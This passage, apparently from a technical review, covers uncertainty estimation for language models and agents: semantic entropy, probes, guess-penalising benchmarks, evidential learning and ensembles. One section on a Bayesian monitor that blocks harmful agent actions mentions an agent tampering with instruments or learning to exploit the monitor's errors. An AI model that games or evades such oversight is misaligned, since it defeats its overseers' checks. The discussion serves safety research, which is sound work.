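Language models add a difficulty, because one answer can have many wordings. Ten differently worded sentences that all name Paris as the capital of France have an entropy of 3.3 bits if each counts as a separate answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure entropy over meanings instead:

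1. The model answers the same question ten times, with random variation.
2. A second language model checks pairs of answers. If each implies the other, they go into the same group.
3. The probabilities of the answers in each group are added up, and the entropy is computed over the groups.

The ten sentences about Paris form one group, so their semantic entropy is 0. If six answers name one drug target and four name another, the semantic entropy is 0.97 bits.

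Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They tested it on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, search queries and school maths, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones averaged 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal features. The classifier did even worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions, whereas semantic entropy needs no training examples.

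For longer texts, the researchers split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims and, for each claim, generated questions that it would answer. Claims tended to be false when GPT-4's repeated answers to those questions disagreed. The method outperformed the simpler checks here too.

Semantic entropy doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, as Farquhar and colleagues state. A request to name a river in Europe has high semantic entropy even if the model knows them all, because the method counts each river as a different meaning. The method can also be too strict when it groups answers by meaning. Asked when a television service had launched, a model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year, and the method wrongly marked the answer as a confabulation. Open-ended requests would be a harder test than the benchmark questions, which mostly have one right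 answer, so nearly all variation in the answers reflects ignorance.

A developer can estimate how much of the entropy of the answers comes from an unclear question by adding possible clarifications to the question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues express this as the information gain from a clarification, which is the entropy of the answers before clarification minus their average entropy after it.

Suppose someone asks who won the final without saying which year, and the model gives each of two teams a 50% probability. If adding the year raises one team's probability to 100%, the difference in uncertainty is 1 bit, and the monitor should prompt the user for the year. If both probabilities stay at 50%, the difference is 0 and asking about the year won't help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that most work on language models measures only total uncertainty and uses it only to accept or reject answers.

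### What later tests found

Semantic entropy cannot detect errors that a model repeats. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and separated the two with an AUROC of just 0.58. Probes, small classifiers trained to predict correctness from a model's internal activations, reached 0.77 to 0.92. The activations evidently contain information about these errors that is missing from repeated answers, but extracting it required labelled examples.

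Very small models can have the opposite problem, giving inconsistent answers even though the entropy on each word is near zero. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example in which a model with half a billion parameters chose option D with an entropy of 0.000 bits, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. Five draws from a distribution that certain would almost never produce four different answers. The two measurements must therefore reflect different sampling conditions, so the size of the gap between them is weak evidence of the model's uncertainty in normal use.

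Low entropy becomes a less useful sign that an answer is informed as models learn to refuse more often. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained to say "I don't know" says it with low entropy, just as it states facts it is sure of. It also found that the signal reverses for requests for citations, so a monitor would need to look up the citations.

### Predicting what a larger model would know

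Detecting ignorance specifically requires examples of uncertainty that more knowledge would remove. More knowledge can settle how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has essentially one correct continuation, but not "Vänern is", which has many. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, find such examples by comparing a small model with a larger one. If the small model is unsure of the next token (a word or piece of a word) and the larger model is nearly certain, they count the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. If both are unsure, they count it as roughly aleatoric.

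They then trained linear probes to predict this label from the small model's activations alone. The text came from Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended. Tokens that one model is uncertain about tend to be uncertain for the other too, so they compared only tokens on which the small model had similar entropy, for example between 2 and 3 bits. They also balanced the two classes and the preceding tokens to stop the probes from relying on simple cues.

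| Small and large model | Test text | AUROC of the linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 and 30 billion parameters | Wikipedia | 0.94 |
| LLaMA, 7 and 30 billion | Questions and answers | 0.88 |
| LLaMA, 7 and 30 billion | Computer code | 0.82 |
| LLaMA, 7 and 30 billion | European Parliament | 0.79 |
| Pythia, 1.4 and 12 billion | Wikipedia | 0.87 |
| Pythia, 1.4 and 12 billion | Computer code | 0.67 |

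The small model's own entropy gave an AUROC of only 0.54 on the first test. The probes were trained only on Wikipedia, so their results on other text suggest that they learned something more general than patterns specific to encyclopedia writing. But these tests excluded tokens on which the larger model was moderately confident. Including them lowered accuracy for the 7- and 65-billion-parameter pair from about 85% to about 75%.

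When neither model has learned a fact, the label wrongly treats the small model's uncertainty about it as aleatoric. The main tests cover tokens where the small model's predictions are visibly uncertain, so they don't show whether a probe would catch a confident but false prediction.

Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a test that needs no larger model and no training. They added a candidate next token to the original text, put the result in front of another copy of the original text, and ran the small model again. The model should tend to copy the candidate if it is uncertain because it lacks a fact, and be less affected if it is uncertain because there are many good continuations. A small network learned to behave this way in a synthetic task with both kinds of uncertainty.

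On real text the effect was weaker. The AUROC was about 0.7 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 0.61 for the 30-billion-parameter one, and the test did no better than chance for Pythia models. The effect also depended on placing a token that marks the start of a new document between the suggestion and the original text. Without this token, the AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.56, so copying can evidently have causes other than a lack of knowledge.

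### How one benchmark penalises guessing

A model may answer a question even when it has usable internal signs that it doesn't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions scored by adding points for correct answers, subtracting points for wrong ones and giving 0 for a refusal. An overall score of 0 means the model gave as many right answers as wrong ones, so guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

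A test that counted only correct answers wouldn't distinguish guessing from refusing. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, but one gets the other 40 wrong while the second declines them. Both are 60% accurate, but their overall scores are 20 and 60. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second in accuracy on these questions, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). That ranking alone doesn't show how often the model guesses when it lacks a fact. Avoiding wrong answers can also raise a model's standing. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that Google model's gains on the firm's overall index to fewer hallucinations.

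Developers' incentives may matter too, because the current version of that index (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives accuracy on these questions twice the weight of avoiding wrong answers. However, the scores measure behaviour rather than uncertainty, so a confident misconception lowers them as much as a wrong answer chosen at random.

### Bounding the probability of harm

When monitoring a system that acts, whether an action could be harmful matters more than whether the input is unusual. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes blocking actions using a posterior over theories of the world, each of which gives a probability that the action causes harm. As with Cohen and Hutter's agent, the concern is that averaging these probabilities can hide a high probability of harm under an unlikely theory. Suppose three theories remain.

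| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 9.9% | 2% | 0.0020 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 60% | 0.0006 |

The average probability of harm is the sum of the products, about 0.35%. Bengio and colleagues prove two more cautious bounds.

If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the monitor can use the theory with the largest product. Here that is theory 2, so the estimate is 2%. With enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than this estimate, because the true theory eventually dominates the posterior. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough.

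An agent that acts and learns changes what it observes, so its data rarely meet that condition. To compute the bound for this case, the monitor ranks theories by posterior probability. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory assigns.

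The guarantee holds because, under Bayesian updating, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior probability, with probability at least 1 − δ. Posterior probabilities add up to 1, so a theory that stays above this floor always passes the test if α is below the floor. If the true theory had a prior probability of 1% and the developer accepts a 5% risk of failure, α must be below 0.05%. Theory 3 then stays in the set and the bound is 60%. With α at 1%, theory 3 is excluded and the bound falls to 2%, but the guarantee no longer holds.

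This approach fits D'Angelo and Henning's point about priors. Theories that agree on all past data can still disagree about a new action, and the bound accounts for the most alarming of them. But the bound needs a prior that includes the true theory. A prior with only two hypotheses, both wrong about the new situation, would give a confident but unfounded bound.

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a simulated game. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 turns, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. The 1,024 possible theories had equal prior probability, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005. With α close to 0, the monitor rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With medium values, the monitor did about as well as one that averages over the posterior, sometimes a little better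 and sometimes worse. With large values, it usually underestimated the risk of dangerous actions.

The threshold for blocking an action also needs care, because risk accumulates over a game. Even a monitor that knew the true theory often let the agent explode when the threshold allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of harm. At 10% per turn, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns is 93%.

Ordinary data can't remove some kinds of ignorance. One theory might define harm by what actually happens, and another by what the instruments record. While the instruments work, both make the same predictions, so the evidence favours neither. With a small enough α, both stay in the set, and the monitor can block a first attempt to tamper with the instruments if tampering is harm under the first theory.

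Bengio and colleagues list what a practical monitor still needs. They have no limit on how overcautious the bound can be, and no efficient way to compute the posterior or to find the most cautious plausible theory. A complete theory of the world is probably too large to use, so the bound would have to work with partial explanations. The monitor also needs a way to assign a probability to harm described in ordinary language. They expect neural networks to do much of the estimating. Such a network could be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar action, or the agent could learn to exploit its errors.

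## Why does minimising a loss not teach a model to report its ignorance?

Evidential deep learning methods train a single network to output a second-order distribution, using ordinary labels and a specially designed loss. Bengs and colleagues raised an objection to such losses in 2022. Its more general form is that no loss calculated from one label at a time can make an honest report of ignorance the only report that minimises it.

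### Why log loss elicits honest probabilities

Suppose a forecaster believes that a coin lands heads with probability q, but reports p. Under log loss, the expected loss in bits is

−q log₂ p − (1 − q) log₂(1 − p)

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which holds only when p = q, so log loss is strictly proper. If q is 0.7, the average loss is 0.88 bits for reporting 0.7, 1 bit for reporting 0.5 and 1.10 bits for reporting 0.9.

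Training on labels works because each label, here a coin flip, is a draw from the coin's true distribution. Over many flips, the share of heads approaches the true probability, and so does the reported probability with the lowest average loss. A network's training data rarely contains the same input twice, so training also relies on the assumption that similar inputs have similar probabilities.

### Scoring a distribution over probabilities

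Now suppose the learner reports a distribution Q over the coin's possible biases. To train it in the same way, developers would need draws from the correct Q. Bengs and colleagues point out that such data can't exist, because the coin has only one bias.

Developers therefore have to score Q against the flips themselves. A common way is to average an ordinary loss over the report:

loss of Q = average, over biases p drawn from Q, of the loss of reporting p

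This equals the expected loss from picking a forecast at random from Q. When the loss is convex, as log loss and squared error are, Jensen's inequality implies that this expected loss is at least the loss of the average forecast. The table compares a spread-out report with one that puts all its probability on the same mean.

| Report | Loss if heads (bits) | Loss if tails (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the weight on 0.5, half on 0.9 | 0.58 | 2.16 |
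| All the weight on 0.7 | 0.51 | 1.74 |

The certain report has a lower loss whichever way the coin lands. The same comparison applies to any spread-out report, so the report with the lowest loss is always a point mass, a distribution with all its weight on one bias.

The report that minimises the average loss is a point mass at 0.7 after 7 heads in 10 flips, and the same point mass after 700 heads in 1,000 flips. A Bayesian learner that starts from a uniform prior would have a posterior with a standard deviation of 0.13 in the first case and 0.014 in the second. A learner trained to minimise the average loss doesn't report this difference, and looks certain after only ten flips.

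Bengs and colleagues show that after 7 heads in 10 tosses, the report that minimises a concave loss is certainty that the coin always lands heads, even though it has already landed tails three times. Concave losses are rare in machine learning.

### What a regulariser changes

The usual remedy is a regulariser, a penalty that keeps the report close to a prior. Training then minimises

average loss of Q over the labels + w × KL(Q, prior)

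where w sets the strength of the penalty. With log loss, we can work out the best report exactly. Let f be the share of heads, and use natural logarithms. The total is the average over Q of

w × [ln Q(p) − ln prior(p) − (f/w) ln p − ((1 − f)/w) ln(1 − p)]

Apart from a constant, this is w times the KL divergence between Q and the distribution proportional to

prior(p) × p^(f/w) × (1 − p)^((1 − f)/w)

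The divergence is lowest when the two distributions are equal, so this distribution is the best report. Bayes' rule gives the same formula, except that it uses the number of heads, fN, instead of f/w and the number of tails, (1 − f)N, instead of (1 − f)/w, where N is the number of flips. The formulas agree only if w = 1/N. For any other w, the learner reports what a Bayesian would believe after 1/w flips, however many flips it has seen.

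The table shows the best report for a coin with 70% heads and a uniform prior. Each row applies whether there are 10 flips, 1,000 or a million.

| w | Effective number of flips | Standard deviation of the report | Average entropy, the aleatoric part (bits) | Mutual-information term (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.88 | 0.0007 |

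The developer's choice of w therefore determines the reported ignorance and also changes the aleatoric estimate. The choice of loss matters too. For the same flips and w = 0.001, squared error gives a standard deviation of 0.022 and log loss gives 0.014.

A loss of this form can still produce a Bayesian posterior. Bissiri and colleagues proved in 2016 that the posterior minimises the total log loss over the data plus a single KL penalty. Dividing this sum by N, the number of training examples, gives the average log loss plus the penalty with weight w = 1/N. Evidential methods instead add the penalty once for every training example, so it never becomes small relative to the log loss.

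Setting w to 1/N would solve the problem for one coin but not for a network with many inputs. Suppose a prompt appears n times in a dataset of N examples, and the network can fit each prompt separately. The penalty for that prompt also appears n times, so the effective sample size is still 1/w. To match Bayesian updating, w would have to be 1/n for that prompt. But n is the amount of relevant evidence, which is much of what the reported uncertainty was supposed to convey. Bengs and colleagues make the related point that if the weight is lowered as data accumulate, something outside the learner controls its reported uncertainty.

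Bengs and colleagues also study regularised losses. They call a loss appropriate if the reported uncertainty falls on average as data accumulate and the report converges to the true probability. They prove that a large regularisation weight w prevents convergence, while a small w makes the best report a point mass from the start.

*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) identifies an error in these proofs. They treat the entropy of a point mass as 0, but over a continuous range it is minus infinity. A point mass therefore incurs an infinite penalty, so it is not the best report for any positive w. The conclusion that these losses are not appropriate still holds, because the spread doesn't shrink as data accumulate.

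The 2022 paper's simulation doesn't show this fixed spread. For a fair coin and w = 1, the entropy of the best report fell from 9.6 bits after 10 flips to 3.2 bits after 100,000 (a uniform report has 9.97 bits). With a penalty for every example, the entropy would have stayed the same as the number of flips grew. The results depend almost entirely on the ratio of flips to w, which suggests that the simulation applied one penalty to the whole dataset, much as Bissiri and colleagues' formula does.

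### Beliefs with the same mean

A different loss might seem able to avoid these problems. To test this, let L(R, heads) and L(R, tails) be the losses that any scoring method gives to a report R. A learner with belief Q about the bias p expects a loss of

average over Q of [p × L(R, heads) + (1 − p) × L(R, tails)]

The two losses don't depend on p, so the expression equals

m × L(R, heads) + (1 − m) × L(R, tails)

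where m is the mean of Q. The spread of the belief has no effect on the expected loss.

Suppose one learner knows that a coin is fair and another considers every bias equally likely. Both beliefs have a mean of 1/2, so any report has the same expected loss for both learners, and the same reports are best for both. A strictly proper scoring rule would have to make each learner's own belief its only best report, which is impossible because their beliefs differ.

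The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the loss or on any regulariser. It also holds for more than two outcomes, with m replaced by the vector of average probabilities, and for numerical outcomes, with m replaced by the averaged predictive distribution. However, it assumes that each loss depends on a single outcome. If a loss scored two flips of the same coin together, the average of p² would also matter, which is 1/4 for the fair coin but 1/3 for the trick coin.

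A rule can still be proper in the weaker sense that an honest report is always one of the best. But under such a rule, the learner who knows the coin is fair could report complete ignorance without increasing its expected loss, because the two learners share the same best reports. If a rule isn't weakly proper, some learners do better by reporting a distribution they don't believe. A loss on single labels can therefore be unaffected by the spread or push it towards a particular value, but it can't ensure that learners report it honestly.

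Training on data has the same limitation. The average loss of a report on a set of flips is

f × L(R, heads) + (1 − f) × L(R, tails)

Under any fixed loss, a given report has the same average loss on 7 heads in 10 flips as on 700 in 1,000, so the same reports minimise it on both datasets. A real network might still behave differently on the two, for example because training stopped early, but minimising the loss doesn't require it to.

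### What the 2023 theorems establish

In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) aim to extend the earlier results from particular losses to losses in general. They define proper scoring rules for second-order reports and prove that certain classes of losses cannot be even weakly proper.

The theorem on classification has two cases. The first covers losses that are almost continuous and rank reports strictly by their mean. A loss ranks reports this way if, for every possible outcome, one report has a lower loss than another exactly when it gives that outcome a higher average probability.

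This case appears to be wrong as stated. A counterexample is the squared error, or Brier score, of the report's mean. For a coin, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, the loss is

(mean of the report − outcome)²

This loss meets the theorem's conditions because it is continuous, and reports with higher means have lower losses if the coin lands heads and higher losses if it lands tails. But the expected loss is lowest when the report's mean equals the belief's mean, so no report has a lower expected loss than an honest one. The rule is therefore weakly proper, which contradicts the theorem.

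The mistake is in one step of the proof. It compares certainty that the coin always lands tails with a belief whose mean probability of heads is m, and it requires m to be positive but below a bound. The proof treats this as always achievable, but the bound itself depends on m. For the squared error of the mean, the bound is

1 / (1 + (1 − (1 − m)²) / m²) = m/2

No positive m is less than m/2. Both the published paper and Bengs and colleagues' preprint contain this step. The published conclusion adds that the results don't completely exclude the existence of a proper rule, but the theorem and this part of its proof are unchanged.

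The theorem's second case requires two reports and an outcome with the following properties:

- The first report has a lower loss on that outcome, although it gives the outcome a lower average probability.
- The first report's losses on the other outcomes, each measured relative to its loss on that outcome, add up to no more than the second report's do.

For two outcomes, these conditions mean that the first report has a lower loss whichever outcome occurs. A learner who believes the second report would get a lower loss by giving the first, so the rule can't be proper. Bengs and colleagues say this case covers losses with a regulariser that favours flat distributions.

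A second theorem concerns numerical outcomes. Its first case covers losses that are lower exactly when the report's mean is closer to the outcome. This case has the same problem. The squared distance between the report's mean and the outcome meets its conditions but is also weakly proper. The second case covers losses that give a learner who knows the outcome's distribution a lower expected loss for reporting something less certain.

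These errors don't show that evidential learning works, because the losses in the counterexamples don't depend on the spread. A network trained on the squared error of its report's mean could output any spread without changing its loss. The argument from equal means still rules out strictly proper losses, and it doesn't need the theorems' conditions.

### Four outputs for three quantities

*Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) applies evidential learning to numerical predictions. The network assumes that outcomes follow a normal distribution and outputs four numbers that describe its uncertainty about that distribution's mean and variance. The first, γ, is the predicted value. The other three determine the two kinds of uncertainty:

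aleatoric variance = β / (α − 1)

epistemic variance = β / ((α − 1) × ν)

Roughly, ν is the number of imagined observations behind the estimated mean. The loss averages over the unknown mean and variance before comparing the prediction with the outcome. This leaves a bell-shaped curve with three features: its centre, the thickness of its tails and its width. The centre is γ, the tails depend on α, and the squared width is

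β(1 + ν) / (αν)

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) points out that three features can't determine four numbers. The table gives an example with α = 2 and a width of 3.

| ν | β | Squared width | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 9 | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 16.4 | 9 | 16.4 | 1.6 |

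All three rows predict outcomes equally well, and each has a total variance of 18. But most of that variance is attributed to ignorance in the first row and to chance in the last.

The method also has a regulariser, which multiplies the prediction error by 2ν + α. This doesn't correctly separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Reducing ν lowers the penalty, and adjusting β at the same time keeps the predictions unchanged. With enough training, ν would approach 0 whatever the data, and nearly all the uncertainty would count as epistemic.

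In practice the method often gives sensible results. Meinert and colleagues repeated its original test, training 50 small networks from different random starts to learn a cubic curve from 1,000 noisy points between −4 and 4. As in the original, epistemic uncertainty was high outside the range of the training data, where it should be.

Meinert and colleagues attribute this success to how training proceeds. Where the network fits the data poorly, the regulariser pushes ν down faster, especially in the first passes through the data. Training ends before ν reaches 0, so its final value mainly reflects how quickly the network learned each part of the curve. They call the method a heuristic and conclude that only relative differences in its epistemic uncertainty are meaningful.

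The aleatoric estimate was further off, peaking at about 0.7 although the noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere. The width of the predicted curve was close to 3, so Meinert and colleagues propose using that width as the aleatoric estimate. They propose 1/√ν as a relative measure of epistemic uncertainty. They also propose dividing the prediction error in the regulariser by the width, because noise can otherwise affect the epistemic estimate when some regions are noisier than others.

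*Deep Evidential Regression* reports calibrated uncertainty on unfamiliar data and stresses that the method is fast, but acknowledges that tuning the regulariser is one of its main limitations. The method could give fast, useful warnings even if Meinert and colleagues are right, because their criticism is about whether its numbers measure the quantities they are named after.

### Tests of evidential networks

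*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reference distribution against which researchers can judge whether reported uncertainty is faithful. This distribution describes how an ordinary network's predictions would vary if developers trained it on many new datasets of the same size. For a coin with a 70% chance of heads, the estimated chance would vary with a standard deviation of 0.145 across sets of 10 flips and 0.0145 across sets of 1,000.

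Jürgens and colleagues analyse evidential methods for classification, numerical prediction and counts, and conclude from theory and experiments that these methods don't reproduce the reference distribution. They acknowledge that this distribution is only one possible standard, since statisticians don't agree on a single right way to represent epistemic uncertainty. A Bayesian with a strong prior, for example, could reasonably report something different.

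Shen and colleagues studied what evidential classifiers learn. They showed that several losses with different justifications are mathematically equivalent, or nearly so, and lead to the same target. With the usual uniform prior, the target for each class's Dirichlet parameter is

1 + (true probability of the class) / w

The number of training examples doesn't appear in the target. For two classes, the target is the regularised report derived above, once there is enough data for the observed shares to match the true probabilities.

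Experiments with image classifiers matched the formula. As Shen and colleagues increased the amount of training data, test accuracy rose, but the mutual-information term stayed almost constant. The aleatoric estimate also changed with w, although the randomness of the labels did not.

The same classifiers can still detect unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, detection generally improved as Shen and colleagues reduced w from 0.1 to 0.0001. At 0.0001, training pushes the classifier to report its prediction for each familiar image as if 10,000 labels supported it, which makes the Dirichlet parameters add up to a very large number. If the sum is smaller on unfamiliar images, it can be used to detect them. Shen and colleagues compare this to an existing type of detector that learns an unfamiliarity score but is not presented as a measure of epistemic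 uncertainty.

Some evidential methods estimate how densely the training data cover the area around an input, and use the result as the missing number of observations, n. Shen and colleagues found that these methods had no clear advantage on real images.

Their own solution takes the spread from several classifiers, each trained on a random subset of the data. They then train one network to reproduce the range of the classifiers' predictions. This network is as fast as other evidential networks, and its epistemic uncertainty falls as data accumulate. The network was also among the best at detecting unfamiliar images and its own mistakes. But developers have to train all the classifiers first, which removes much of the saving in computation.

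Jürgens and colleagues note that detecting unfamiliar inputs, like active learning, requires only relative uncertainty. A detector can work even when every value is wrong as a measure of ignorance, if unfamiliar inputs get higher values than familiar ones. This is a good defence of evidential networks as detectors, but the loss doesn't guarantee that ranking, so developers have to test it on the kinds of input they expect to meet.

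### Does an unscored quantity still matter?

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that an honest spread can matter even if no loss on single outcomes can reward it. They accept the results of Bengs and colleagues, but hold that information can help a decision-maker even if a particular framework can't assign it a value. Their example is someone who can postpone a decision until more information arrives.

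Suppose a treatment gives a patient a benefit of 1 if it works and a harm of 1 if it doesn't. A doctor knows that treatment A works for exactly half of patients. Treatment B is new and works for either 10% or 90% of patients, with equal probability. For a patient who needs a decision today, both treatments have an expected benefit of 0.

If the doctor can wait for a trial that reveals each treatment's success rate, the doctor would learn nothing new about A from it. If the trial shows that B works for 90% of patients, the expected benefit of giving B is 0.8, and if it shows 10%, the doctor can avoid B. Before the trial, waiting is therefore worth 0.4 per future patient for B and nothing for A. Both treatments have a mean success rate of 1/2, so the doctor needs to know the spread to decide whether to wait.

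Hullman and colleagues are right that the spread can be valuable, and they point to Bayesian models, where a prior over the parameters makes this uncertainty explicit. But that doesn't make a network's reported spread reliable. If w had determined the spread, a doctor might wait for a trial of a treatment whose success rate is already well known.

### Which alignment methods does this affect?

The result applies to models that learn to report their ignorance from a loss on individual labels, but many alignment methods estimate uncertainty in other ways.

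| Method | Source of the uncertainty estimate | Does the result apply? |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model that outputs its own epistemic uncertainty | A loss on individual labels | Yes |
| Language model that learns to say how firmly it holds a probability | A score for each answer | Yes |
| Language model that learns to give the probability that its answer is right | A proper scoring rule | No |
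| Reward model that predicts how much people's ratings vary | A loss on individual ratings | No, because this variation is aleatoric |
| Ensemble or approximate posterior | Variation among several predictions | Not directly, since no single model reports the spread |
| Penalty for unusual embeddings or rare actions | A formula applied to the training data | No |

Some reward models' uncertainty is harder to classify as epistemic or aleatoric. For example, the loss that trains Sun and colleagues' PURM depends only on a Bradley-Terry probability averaged over each response's possible rewards. The loss is therefore the same whether a given variance comes from ignorance or from inconsistent annotators. PURM's uncertainty did rise on unfamiliar material, but its loss gives no reason to think that rise measures missing knowledge.

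The damage also depends on how developers use the estimate. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs only requires an estimate that ranks inputs correctly by uncertainty. Pessimism, which subtracts the uncertainty from the prediction, also requires the estimate to be the right size. Suppose an evidential model with w = 0.1 predicts that 70% of users will approve of a reply, and the developer subtracts one standard deviation. The deduction is 13 percentage points whether the reply has ten ratings or ten thousand, so the policy would keep avoiding the reply long after the developer had enough ratings to judge it.

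Active learning has a similar problem when choosing between familiar comparisons. For a comparison that people decide 70 to 30, the same model's mutual-information term is 0.06 bits however many labels it was trained on. An algorithm that uses this value can't distinguish the comparisons that people have already labelled thousands of times from the rest.

A language model can still learn to say "I don't know". An answer to a factual question is either right or wrong, so log loss can teach a model to report a 60% chance of being right when it gets 60% of such questions right. Developers can also train it to decline to answer when that chance is too low. But scoring each stated probability against a single outcome gives the model no incentive to report honestly whether looking something up would change the 60%.

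## Do ensembles and Bayesian methods escape this problem?

The argument from equal means doesn't directly cover ensembles, because no member outputs an estimate of its own epistemic uncertainty. It also doesn't cover a Bayesian posterior, which gets its spread from a prior and Bayes' rule and so doesn't need a loss that rewards the right spread.

The impossibility result therefore doesn't rule out a faithful estimate from either method, but it doesn't guarantee one. The training loss doesn't score the disagreement between ensemble members, so training doesn't correct it when it is too large or too small.

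### When every member finds the same best predictor

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) mainly disputes the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, but two of its theorems concern ensembles. The first applies, for example, to a machine with a hidden switch that is equally likely to set its success rate at 10% or 90%. The available data are flips of an unrelated fair coin, so they contain no information about the switch.

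The right forecast for the machine is 50%, and the mutual-information term is 0.368 nats (units of entropy under natural logarithms), which equals the 0.53 bits for the pair at 0.1 and 0.9. In a faithful ensemble, half the members would predict 10% and half 90%.

Young considers networks that learn from many such tasks, each with its own hidden switch. Log loss then has one best predictor, which always outputs 50%. Every ensemble member approaches it, so their disagreement shrinks even though the position of the switch remains as uncertain as before. Theorem 5 generalises this. If the networks can represent the unique best predictor, and training brings each of them close to it from any random start, then every continuous measure of their disagreement goes to 0.

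In Young's experiment, the true value was 0.368 nats throughout. The estimate from eight small networks fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end. The early estimate was closer to the truth only by accident, since it came from the networks' random starting weights.

The ensemble's members have learned everything there is to know about the collection of tasks, in which the machine succeeds half the time, so their agreement correctly indicates no ignorance about that average. It is a mistake to read that agreement as knowledge of the switch in the task at hand. The same mistake is possible with any model that learns across many tasks and then predicts from examples in its prompt, as language models do. Theorem 5 is less relevant to an ensemble trained on one fixed dataset, which is how developers usually build reward-model ensembles.

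### When many predictors fit the data equally well

Young's Theorem 6 covers a simple version of that case. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has inputs (1, 0) and outcome 3. Training moves w₁ to 3 but never changes w₂, because w₂ has no effect on the training error. For the new input (1, 1), each ensemble member predicts 3 plus its own random starting value of w₂. If those starting values have standard deviation α, the variance of the ensemble's predictions is α².

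With more weights than examples and no noise in the data, the general formula is

ensemble variance = α² × ‖Px‖²

where Px is the part of the new input x that no combination of training inputs can reproduce. A Bayesian whose prior gives each weight an independent normal distribution with standard deviation τ would report

posterior variance = τ² × ‖Px‖²

The ensemble's variance is therefore (α/τ)² times the correct variance. If τ is 1, the correct variance in the example is 1, but the ensemble's variance is 0.01 when α is 0.1 and 4 when α is 2. Developers choose α to make training work rather than to express a belief.

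Young checked the formula with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 members. The median error was 1.9% over starting scales that differed by a factor of about 300. The ensemble matched the Bayesian answer only where α equaled τ. These results confirm the algebra for linear models. Young argues that practical ensembles fall between the cases the two theorems describe, because developers stop training early and tune the starting scale.

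In the linear case, both variances share the factor ‖Px‖², so the ensemble ranks inputs by uncertainty exactly as this Bayesian model does. That ranking is enough to flag uncertain inputs, but pessimism also requires the right scale. A developer who subtracts one ensemble standard deviation would subtract a tenth of the right amount when α is 0.1 and twice the right amount when α is 2.

Even the ranking can fail in more realistic models. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) study ensembles whose members each have their own random features and learn only the weights on them. They prove that, with more features than training examples, the average of infinitely many members equals a single infinitely wide model. The ensemble's variance is therefore the expected squared gap between one member's prediction and the wide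 model's, so it measures how much a prediction would change if developers enlarged the model. If the features are Gaussian, this variance is a fixed multiple of a Gaussian process's posterior variance. With ReLU features, the two variances differed substantially from input to input.

Other training settings also affect disagreement. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) concludes from real datasets that variability in the training procedure is probably the largest component of epistemic uncertainty. In *JUCAL* (2026), Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues point out that batch size, learning rate and dropout rate change how much members differ, although developers usually choose these settings for other reasons.

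Heiss and colleagues correct the disagreement among ensemble members after training. One constant multiplies each member's deviation from the ensemble's average scores, and another adjusts how confident every member is. They choose both constants to minimize log loss on held-out labels. In text classification, a corrected ensemble of five could outperform ensembles of up to 50 that had only one correction, for total uncertainty.

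Better forecasts don't establish that the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is right, however, because this loss depends only on the averaged prediction. The held-out labels also can't determine the right scale for inputs unlike those in the held-out set. If all members have converged to the same predictor, scaling has no effect because they don't disagree.

### Why estimates shrink as networks grow

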